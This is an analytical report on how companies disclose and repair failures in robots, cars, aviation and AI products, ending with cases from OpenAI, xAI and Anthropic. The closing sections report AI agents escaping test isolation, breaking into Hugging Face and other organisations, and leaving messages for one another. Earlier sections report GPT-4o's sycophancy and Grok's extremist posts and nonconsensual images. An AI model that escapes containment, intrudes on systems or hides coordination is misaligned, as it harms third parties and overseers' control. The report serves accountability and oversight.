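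Cost did not always decide whether a firm made a fix. Uber and Amazon accepted expensive changes, while nobody is known to have put a cheap barrier around Unitree's kicking robot. A low price also doesn't show whether a fix is good. NHTSA's recall queries about Tesla and Waymo both concern remote patches, which a firm can send before it fully understands a fault.

Compulsory reporting has a mixed record of prompting repairs. Tesla began work on detecting poor visibility the day after it reported a fatal crash, and GoPro faced a strict deadline for reporting hazards. But Waymo patched the school-bus fault before it filed a recall, and Uber made broad repairs although Arizona had required no safety filing. Specific written instructions helped most when a firm left something out, since NHTSA's instructions made Cruise's omission easier to punish.

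Lawsuits explain the least about whether firms fixed the fault. Amazon's Oregon crashes hurt nobody, so no injured person could sue. Tesla lost a verdict of about $243 million in Miami and still redacts nearly every description of a driver-assistance crash. Plaintiffs can uncover evidence that a company has failed to produce, as they did in Miami, but the prospect of more lawsuits also gives the company a reason to release less.

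Some of the apparent effect of permits may be due to fleet ownership instead, and these cases are not enough to rule that out. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Amazon needed official acceptance, but they also ran their own fleets. GoPro, DJI and Unitree sold machines to customers, as Tesla does with its driver-assistance cars. A company that runs its own fleet can patch every machine and read all the logs, and it loses revenue each day the fleet stands idle.

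### What silence could have cost Cruise

A simple model can compare the deterrent effect of a permit with that of fines. Suppose a firm counts only money. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover a failure it has kept quiet about, *F* the fines that follow, *L* the business it loses if found out, and *D* the cost of disclosing the failure now. The firm withholds the facts when:

p × (F + L) < D

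Cruise's three penalties totaled $2,112,500, so *F* is about $2.1 million. The other values need assumptions:

- *L* is $1 billion. No public figure gives the value of Cruise's permit, so this takes a tenth of the $10 billion that GM had spent on the company.
- *p* is 50 percent.
- Discovery is certain to cost Cruise the whole $1 billion.
- Cruise pays the fines only if it withholds the facts and someone finds out.
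- The settlement with the injured woman is left out, because Cruise would probably have owed her compensation either way.

The expected cost of silence is then 0.5 × $1,002.1 million, or about $501 million. Silence would be cheaper only if disclosure cost more than that. Losing the permit accounts for $500 million of the deterrent, and the fines account for about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent. That percentage is the same for any value of *p*. For the fines to make up half the deterrent, the lost business would have to be worth only $2.1 million.

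In October 2023, Cruise's lawyers could not have known the final penalties and might have feared much larger ones. But even if Cruise had been fined $139 million, the current maximum for a related series of violations of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, fines would have made up only about 12 percent of the deterrent.

An honest report might also have led to a suspension, because the DMV suspended Cruise partly for how the car had behaved. The calculation so far leaves out that risk. Let *q* be the chance that disclosure would have cost Cruise the same $1 billion. Then *D* includes q × L, and the permit's net deterrent against silence is (p − q) × L.

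| Chance that disclosure costs the permit | Permit's net deterrent | Fines' deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | $1.1 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $1.1 million |
| 50% | None | $1.1 million |
| 100% | −$500 million | $1.1 million |

In the last row, officials would suspend the firm whether it confessed or was caught, so it could keep its permit, worth $500 million, only by staying silent and escaping detection. Firms are therefore more candid with a regulator that can stop their business if they believe it will treat those that come forward much better than those it catches.

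Anyone at Cruise who corrected the record would have faced an awkward conversation that day, while losing the permit was only a possibility. The model can show what these incentives favored, but Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the Nissan and probably never weighed them, and even a large penalty does little to deter people who aren't thinking about it.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

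In September 2015, GM, Cruise's owner, agreed to forfeit $900 million for withholding information about a defect, more than 400 times Cruise's later penalties combined. The facts below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

The ignition switch in several GM models could slip out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, which could shut off the engine and disable the front air bags. Engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch turned too easily. When drivers reported stalls in 2004 and 2005, GM decided the stalls were not a safety concern and rejected a change to the key that would have greatly reduced them for less than a dollar a car.

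By the spring of 2012, GM staff had connected the switch to air-bag failures in fatal crashes. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five days, but GM took about 20 months. Staff kept the inquiry outside the normal recall process until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle the deadly problem." During the first year of that delay, dealers were still selling used cars that had the switch and came with certificates stating that their ignition systems met safety standards.

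So GM put managing the story ahead of a recall, even though the eventual penalty was enormous. One reason may be that discovery seemed unlikely. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) notes that NHTSA considered formally investigating the switch in 2007 and 2010, and decided against it both times.

If GM's staff had foreseen the $900 million penalty but put the chance of discovery at 5 percent, the expected penalty would have been $45 million. Recalling 2.6 million cars at an assumed $20 each would have cost $52 million, so a firm that counted only the penalty would still have kept quiet. GM's staff also had little reason to foresee such a large penalty, because Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement over hidden defects came in March 2014, a month after GM finally began its recall.

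On top of the $900 million, GM set aside $625 million for victims, according to Cho and colleagues. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths at the time of the agreement, while the count they cite links the defect to 124. But GM could keep selling its other cars, whereas Cruise lost the right to run its only service. Large fines can replace the threat of losing a permit only if firms expect someone to find the fault.

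Cho and colleagues also modeled mathematically how publicity affects a carmaker's decision to disclose a defect. In the United States, NHTSA announces its investigations while they are under way, whereas the British regulator waits until it has confirmed a defect. In the model, an announcement hurts sales even if the suspicion proves false, which raises the cost of reporting. Under both policies, carmakers have a reason to hide a defect that very likely exists but would do only moderate harm. Only the American policy also gives them a reason to hide a defect that has a moderate chance of existing but could do serious harm.

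Cho and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators investigate in confidence when the potential harm is serious. This would be hard to defend to someone who buys a car during the investigation. Their evidence is also weak. They point out that the best-known cover-ups were discovered in the United States rather than Britain, but a more secretive system like Britain's might leave more cover-ups undiscovered.

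### Evidence from car recalls

The robot cases suggest that pressure gets firms to act, but firms may learn less from a mandated recall than from a voluntary one. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied all recalls by companies selling passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They found that voluntary recalls reduced a carmaker's later involuntary recalls more than mandated ones did, and attributed this at least partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls.

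A drop in involuntary recalls may mean that a company builds better cars, or that it has started recalling them before the government insists. Recalling cars sooner is still an improvement, but it isn't evidence of fewer faults.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) analyzed 459 yearly observations of 27 car makes between 1995 and 2011. They found that increases in recall size led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, and that better reliability explained part of this effect. The gains in reliability were larger at firms whose models shared more parts and factories, and smaller for brands with a reputation for quality. If the same holds for robots, a company like Waymo, whose cars share much of their software, should be able to apply a lesson across its fleet quickly, but its good reputation might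 make it less eager to learn.

Publicity seems to influence voluntary recalls too. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found a link between news coverage and voluntary recalls, but only for severe defects, and found no such effect on involuntary recalls. The robot cases fit this only in part. News coverage preceded Waymo's school-bus recall, but Unitree is not known to have responded to coverage of the kick.

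Investors may discourage early action. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Chen, Ganesan and Liu examined consumer-product recalls over 12 years and found that proactive recalls hurt a firm's share price more than passive ones. They thought investors took early action as a sign of large losses. GoPro's shares also fell sharply after it quickly recalled its Karma drone, but the Karma mattered so much to its plans that a slower recall might have hurt just as much.

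The long-term effect may be the opposite. In *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017) studied 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015, using both short-term share returns and long-term portfolio returns. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, they concluded that starting a recall voluntarily and making remedial efforts afterward were best for a firm's long-term value. The two studies covered different products and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that executives who worry about the short-term share price have a reason to delay recalls that long-term shareholders don't have.

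Carmakers may also delay a recall until a rival announces one. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Wowak and colleagues analyzed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 percent fell into clusters. The average cluster lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The stock-market penalty was up to 67 percent larger for the first recall than for those that followed, so a carmaker could gain by letting a rival go first.

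Some clusters may have innocent causes, such as several carmakers buying the same faulty part, so timing alone can't prove that a firm was waiting. To make waiting riskier, Wowak proposed that NHTSA require firms to report the date they first became aware of a defect, according to the Mendoza School of Business. Recall notices already include a chronology, but firms would find it harder to be vague if asked specifically when they became aware.

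### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have tried to get more candid reports by reducing the consequences for people who make them. Publicity can strongly discourage reporting. In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

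In 2001 Denmark made the reporting of flight safety incidents compulsory, confidential and non-punitive, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others get immunity if they report an incident within 72 hours, unless it involves an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Failing to report is an offense, and so is breaching confidentiality.

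Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at an International Civil Aviation Organization conference. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The law introduced a duty to report, secrecy and immunity together, so we can't tell from the increase which mattered most. But reports had fallen earlier, after secrecy was lost, which suggests that secrecy was important.

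Danish officials also used the reports, which showed many cases of aircraft entering runways without permission. They ran a safety campaign in late 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen lists 23 such cases in private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003 and nine in 2006. The rise may reflect better reporting. The fall probably reflects safer flying, since total reports stayed high, but pilots could also have become less willing to report this particular mistake.

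Prosecution had the opposite effect in the Netherlands. After a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff in Amsterdam in 1998 because another plane was crossing the runway, prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, the number of incident reports filed by controllers fell by half, according to Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal.

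These Danish protections cover individuals. The United States also offers airlines a safe harbor, a legal promise not to use a candid report, or not to use it fully, against the firm that made it. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that promptly reports an accidental violation can avoid a civil penalty if it stops the violation and develops a lasting fix. In *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) argue from two case studies that officials also learn from such programs how an industry works in practice, which they would not learn from a list of violations.

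But Southwest Airlines showed that a firm can use a safe harbor without making the repair. In March 2007 it told an FAA inspector that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The inspector encouraged the airline to use the disclosure program and did not order it to ground the planes. Southwest flew them 1,451 more times over eight days, and later found cracks in five of them, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008). The FAA had already accepted several similar disclosures from the airline without making sure it had solved the underlying problem.

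The FAA then required senior managers to approve each disclosure, but six years later the auditors still found weak checks. *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined 110 disclosures from ten airlines. For 77, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up. For 42, the file lacked enough information to show that the airline had made the fix properly and that it worked. Some inspectors may have checked without writing it down, but their successors could not have known. At one airline, a new inspector accepted three disclosures about flights with too few attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

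There is good evidence that confidentiality and immunity increase reporting, but they don't lead to repairs unless someone also checks the remedy. For a fault like Waymo's school-bus problem, a safe harbor might bring the first report sooner, but NHTSA would still have to check whether the patch worked.

### Predictions for AI labs

The robot cases and the wider research suggest five predictions about AI labs, the companies that build large AI models. Each comes with a result that would count against it.

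1. Labs will announce fixes sooner for faults that users can reproduce than for faults visible only in their own records, as Unitree's security flaw suggests. This fails if, across at least ten publicized incidents, the median time from the lab's first knowledge of the fault to an announced fix is no shorter for reproducible faults.
2. Where no outside body has to approve a restart, labs will usually keep a faulty system available, or restore it, before outsiders have tested the fix. This fails if outside test results come first in more than half of incidents.
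3. At least a third of the faults that labs say they have fixed will return within a year, in the same product or its successor. Similar failures followed in three of the nine robot cases in which the firm made or announced a software fix, and several of the other fixes have had little outside testing. A lower share would count against the prediction, provided that outsiders kept looking.
4. In their first written reports to regulators, labs will answer the questions on the form but leave out earlier warnings and near misses that it does not ask about. This fails if most first reports include such facts where they exist.
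5. Labs will make costlier changes when they risk losing customers or permission to operate than when they face only a fine. This fails if a lab withdraws or delays a major model after a fine of less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, with no significant business or permission at risk.

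## Chatbot failures at OpenAI and xAI

The best-known chatbot failures at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok) happened in front of users, who could take screenshots and retry the same prompts later to see whether the company's fix had worked. In that respect, these failures were more like Unitree's security flaw than the dragging in San Francisco, where Cruise held the video. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had anything like a carmaker's duty to notify a regulator of a defect. California's law on critical safety incidents took effect only in January 2026 and covers far more serious harms.

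| Case | What failed | Who held the evidence | What the firm had to report | What it said | What it changed, and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training that rewarded flattery | Users; OpenAI for its own tests | No known duty | A thin explanation, then a candid one | Restored the previous version; users could compare the two |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Old instructions, perhaps also the model | Users; xAI for its code | No known duty | Blamed users' prompts, then its own code | Removed the instructions; no known outside test |
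| Grok's images, 2026 | Weak limits on editing photos of real people | Users and researchers | Risk assessments in the EU and UK | Blamed users, later denied that the fault remained | Several restrictions; outsiders still obtained such images |

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may make its answers look preferable without improving them.

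OpenAI monitored the complaints and its own data over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised better training, more user testing before launch and broader evaluations. A reader could easily have concluded that nobody at OpenAI had seen a warning sign.

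OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, corrected that impression with several admissions:

- Some of the expert testers had said before launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.
- Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process.
- Automated tests and a small trial with users had gone well, and OpenAI chose those results over the testers' doubts.
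- OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The second post also gave a likely cause. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model shifts toward whatever scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

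Outside critics may have prompted the fuller account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called the first explanation "paper thin." Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had also found the first explanation thin, but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem." Even so, OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing its testers' doubts than Cruise does for confirming what officials had just watched on video, because outsiders would probably never have learned of those doubts otherwise.

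Outsiders can check only some of what OpenAI promised. They can see whether its release notes describe changes and known limitations, whether it invites volunteers to try models early, and whether it publishes sycophancy results, some of which appeared in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. The most important promise, to block a launch over behavior problems even when the numbers look good, is nearly impossible to verify. Outsiders usually don't hear about launches that OpenAI cancels, and they can't tell from a launch that goes ahead what the testers said.

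The rollback removed the faulty update but not sycophancy, which predated it. OpenAI had worried about the tendency in GPT-4o before April, and Mowshowitz noted that ChatGPT had also been reinforcing some users' delusions before then.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change and promised to publish Grok's system prompt, monitor the chatbot constantly and prevent unauthorized edits, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations*.

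Those measures didn't prevent a worse failure two months later. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Another update went live late on July 7, and over the next 16 hours Grok repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Hitler and referred to itself as "MechaHitler." xAI deleted some posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and changed its prompts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist, antisemitic posts*. Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president, not for the antisemitic posts.

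xAI's explanation changed over the following days. Its first statement said it had acted to block hate speech and thanked X's users for helping it spot where training could improve. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts," which put part of the blame on the people asking. xAI then apologized and blamed its own update, which it said had mistakenly brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. It removed that code, said it had reworked the whole system, and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

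xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. But on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had likewise said that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

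Both accounts could be partly right. The old instructions may have triggered the outburst in a model that was already prone to it. If so, removing them would stop the outburst without fixing the underlying tendency. Publishing the prompt was a useful reform because it let reporters find the "politically incorrect" instruction. But it could not expose instructions added through other code, which is where xAI said the fault was.

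### Sexualized images of real people

On December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the group sampled 20,000 images, classed 12,995 as sexualized and 101 as probably showing minors in a sexualized context, then applied those shares to the estimated 4.6 million images that Grok had posted to X. The estimate for minors rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, which puts the low end above 18,000. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

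In its first official response, on January 3, X blamed users for their prompts and threatened to suspend them, but offered no apology or fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 9 X limited the image tools to paying subscribers, though Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On January 14 X announced new restrictions meant to stop Grok from undressing real people, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). xAI's lawyers later said that the company had also added strict worldwide safeguards by January 20.

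Outsiders tested these fixes almost at once.

| Date in 2026 | Who tested Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 to 16 | Reuters reporters, with photos of themselves | Sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| By January 16 | *The Guardian* | Videos of real women stripping to bikinis, which X let testers post |
| Mid-January | AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | Sexualized images of individuals still possible |
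| January 27 and 28 | Reuters reporters again | Sexualized images in 29 of 43 attempts |
| March 9 | Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online abuse | A sexualized video made from a real person's photo |

Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported the AI Forensics result, and Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* covered the Reuters tests. The second Reuters round is more telling because it followed the January 20 safeguards. The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, which could be due to chance or different prompts. The reporters often told Grok that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity, so their results don't show whether Grok would have produced it.

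Reuters found that after the fix, Grok's public account produced fewer of the images, but the chatbot still made them in private. xAI had therefore made the most progress on publicly visible output. Asked about Grok's results, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies." ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so a stricter fix was feasible.

### The regulators and the Dutch court

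Several authorities acted within weeks. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12. On January 16, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced a demand that xAI stop the images immediately. On January 26, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case examining, among other things, whether X sent the required risk assessment before adding Grok's features. An official said the Commission was not convinced by X's measures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

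These investigations have been slow. Ofcom's researchers examined Grok on X in February and March, as its *Transparency notice* had announced, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reported no findings by October 14. The EU case was also undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Ofcom (2026) also explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because British law mostly covers content that users share or find through search.

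The Amsterdam District Court moved faster. Offlimits wrote to the companies on February 4 and sued later that month. On March 6 the companies' lawyers replied that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Offlimits made its video three days later.

According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies replied that Grok on X refused the foundation's prompts when they retried them. They had not tried prompts with children's ages, because such tests are illegal. They also conceded that no safeguard could be fully effective. The judge found these answers hard to reconcile with a categorical denial and ruled that the companies had not shown their measures worked.

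The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only a tool, much as Tesla holds drivers responsible for Autopilot crashes. The judge replied that xAI should prevent unlawful images because it controls what Grok can do. On March 26 the court banned the images in the Netherlands and barred X from offering Grok while violations continued. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

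### Rollbacks and recalls

Rolling back a model is similar in speed and cost to patching a vehicle remotely, and in some respects it is the better remedy. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could replace the model for everyone in about a day, whereas Tesla's Autopilot patch had not reached every recalled car after two years. A rollback also restores software that many people have already used, while a new patch can introduce new faults.

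But a company can roll back only if it has an acceptable earlier version. Image editing was a new feature, so the equivalent for xAI would have been to switch it off until the safeguards worked, but xAI restricted it instead. A rollback also can't undo harm. Images already copied stay in circulation, and someone who stopped taking medication because a chatbot's reply endorsed the idea doesn't get a correction.

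The greatest difference is in oversight after the fix. A carmaker that patches a safety defect must also file a recall notice, and NHTSA can later check the remedy through a recall query. OpenAI's second post contained much of what a recall notice would, but OpenAI decided whether to write it and what to include. No public body is known to have tested the restored model or the changes to the launch process. For Grok, the Dutch judge did something close to a recall query, because a foundation had the money and the screenshots to bring a case.

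Outsiders can check chatbots more easily than cars. Nine reporters with ordinary accounts tested xAI's fix for five days and learned more about it than the public has learned about Tesla's fix from the company's confidential answers to NHTSA. Outsiders lose this advantage with the most serious fault, because testers who try to produce sexual images of children may be committing a crime.

### How the predictions fare

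As predicted, announced fixes often failed in these cases. Grok's May 2025 safeguards did not prevent the July posts, and its January 2026 restrictions did not stop the images. Similar failures therefore followed at least two of the four fixes, more than the predicted one-third, though four famous cases are a very small and unrepresentative sample.

xAI fits the expectation that labs keep a faulty system running until outsiders have tested the fix, since it left image editing available throughout. OpenAI mostly doesn't fit, because it withdrew the whole update without a regulator asking it to, though it lost little by doing so.

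Users could see all three faults, so these cases can't show whether labs fix reproducible faults sooner than hidden ones. They do show that labs don't always respond quickly to visible faults. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt within three days of the first rollout, while X took 16 days to announce a general restriction on undressing real people.

xAI's conduct fits badly with the prediction that labs will answer a regulator's questions and leave out whatever the form does not ask. Its lawyers flatly denied the fault. X's three yearly risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok at all, although Vergnolle argues that the law required it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

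The link between costly repairs and the threat of losing business remains largely untested. Neither company accepted anything like Amazon's two-month suspension of drone deliveries, and charging for image tools may have earned X money. The Dutch order was the strongest pressure on xAI because it put the feature itself at risk. It required the companies to explain in writing to Offlimits, but not to the public, how they had complied. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on xAI's platform. Some may have been old images that nobody had removed, so the report doesn't show whether Grok was still making them.

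## AI agents that acted outside their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, during tests at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, some AI agents reached the real internet and broke into other organizations' computers. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. Unlike Grok's misbehavior, which anyone with an account could watch, these failures were hidden from ordinary users because they happened during the companies' own tests.

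| Case | What failed | Who held the evidence | What the firm had to report | What it said | What it changed, and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Isolation of the test, response to earlier alerts | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unclear | Named its own models, then added details for weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring; own estimate that it would have caught the agents |
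| Anthropic's security tests | Internet access left open, reckless models | Anthropic | Unclear | Blamed the test setup, later the models too | Automatic blocking, rules for outside testers; own tests |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Models misused real websites | Anthropic and the sites' owners | Unclear | Minimal real-world impact | Revised evaluations; no known outside test |

### The breach of Hugging Face

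In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them with the test. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never meant to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

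| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face and in public |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices | |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they advise that it need not stop | |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | |
| July 7 | Security evaluations resume after repairs | |
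| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | |
| July 11 to 13 | | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| July 19 | A new alert sets off an investigation | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and block the evaluation | Hugging Face confirms that the evidence matches its own |
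| July 21 | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to notice and disclose the break-in. It knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used. Its investigators had trouble getting help from leading AI models because safety filters blocked the analysis, according to The Record. They used an open model on their own computers instead. The agents had taken over parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

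OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day it found it, and told the public the next day. That is much faster than Cruise was with California's DMV. But OpenAI may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence when the two companies compared their findings. It could probably have identified OpenAI without being told.

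OpenAI's response to the warnings before July 11 is harder to excuse. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to the evaluation two weeks earlier and let the evaluation continue. They took the compromised service offline on July 5, but the agents found another way out within a day of the restart. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that agents were leaving messages for one another, or what this meant. The company has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

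### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI titled its first announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation." Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, described the post as a confession. The title mildly reframes the incident by putting the partnership before the fact that OpenAI's agents had attacked the partner. OpenAI also called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). With that wording, OpenAI admitted a serious failure while also advertising the model.

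More facts came out over the next seven weeks:

- By July 30 OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also accessed four other services, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.
- In early August it revealed that the agents had breached its own systems before they reached Hugging Face.
- On August 26 it published the technical report, with a detailed chronology of the warnings.
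- On September 9 news reports said that independent investigators had found the agents using more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody could have reconstructed thousands of automated actions in a day. But OpenAI had known since July 5 that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and this seems to have become public only in August. Hugging Face had published its own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Once the victim's account was public, OpenAI would have risked a lot by publishing a vague one.

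OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings. It also gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, so they could publish an independent report. OpenAI said the two groups' task was to assess the models' behavior, and that it was still reviewing its own procedures for responding to such incidents. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's supervision of its staff as well as its software. METR cannot subpoena records, so a lab can decide what METR sees.

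### OpenAI's repairs

By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, but four days later it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. It disconnected the test environment from the internet and began using automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning during training and evaluations. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

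These changes fit the failure well. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the June 27 alert, staff would have needed a good reason to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, this calculation covers only a past event, so it is weaker evidence about agents that find a different way out, as these had done on July 8.

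OpenAI said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The company did not say how much it was slowing down.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar failures on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which it said prompted the search. The same day, it found suspicious transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) and stopped its security evaluations. A week later, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations.

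All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the incident that Anthropic considered most harmful, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted two of the three organizations before it published its account of the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

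Anthropic did not search until a competitor's failure had made the news, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. It described the search as proactive and contrasted its conduct with OpenAI's. It was correct that nobody had forced it to look and that its models had not needed to break out of anything.

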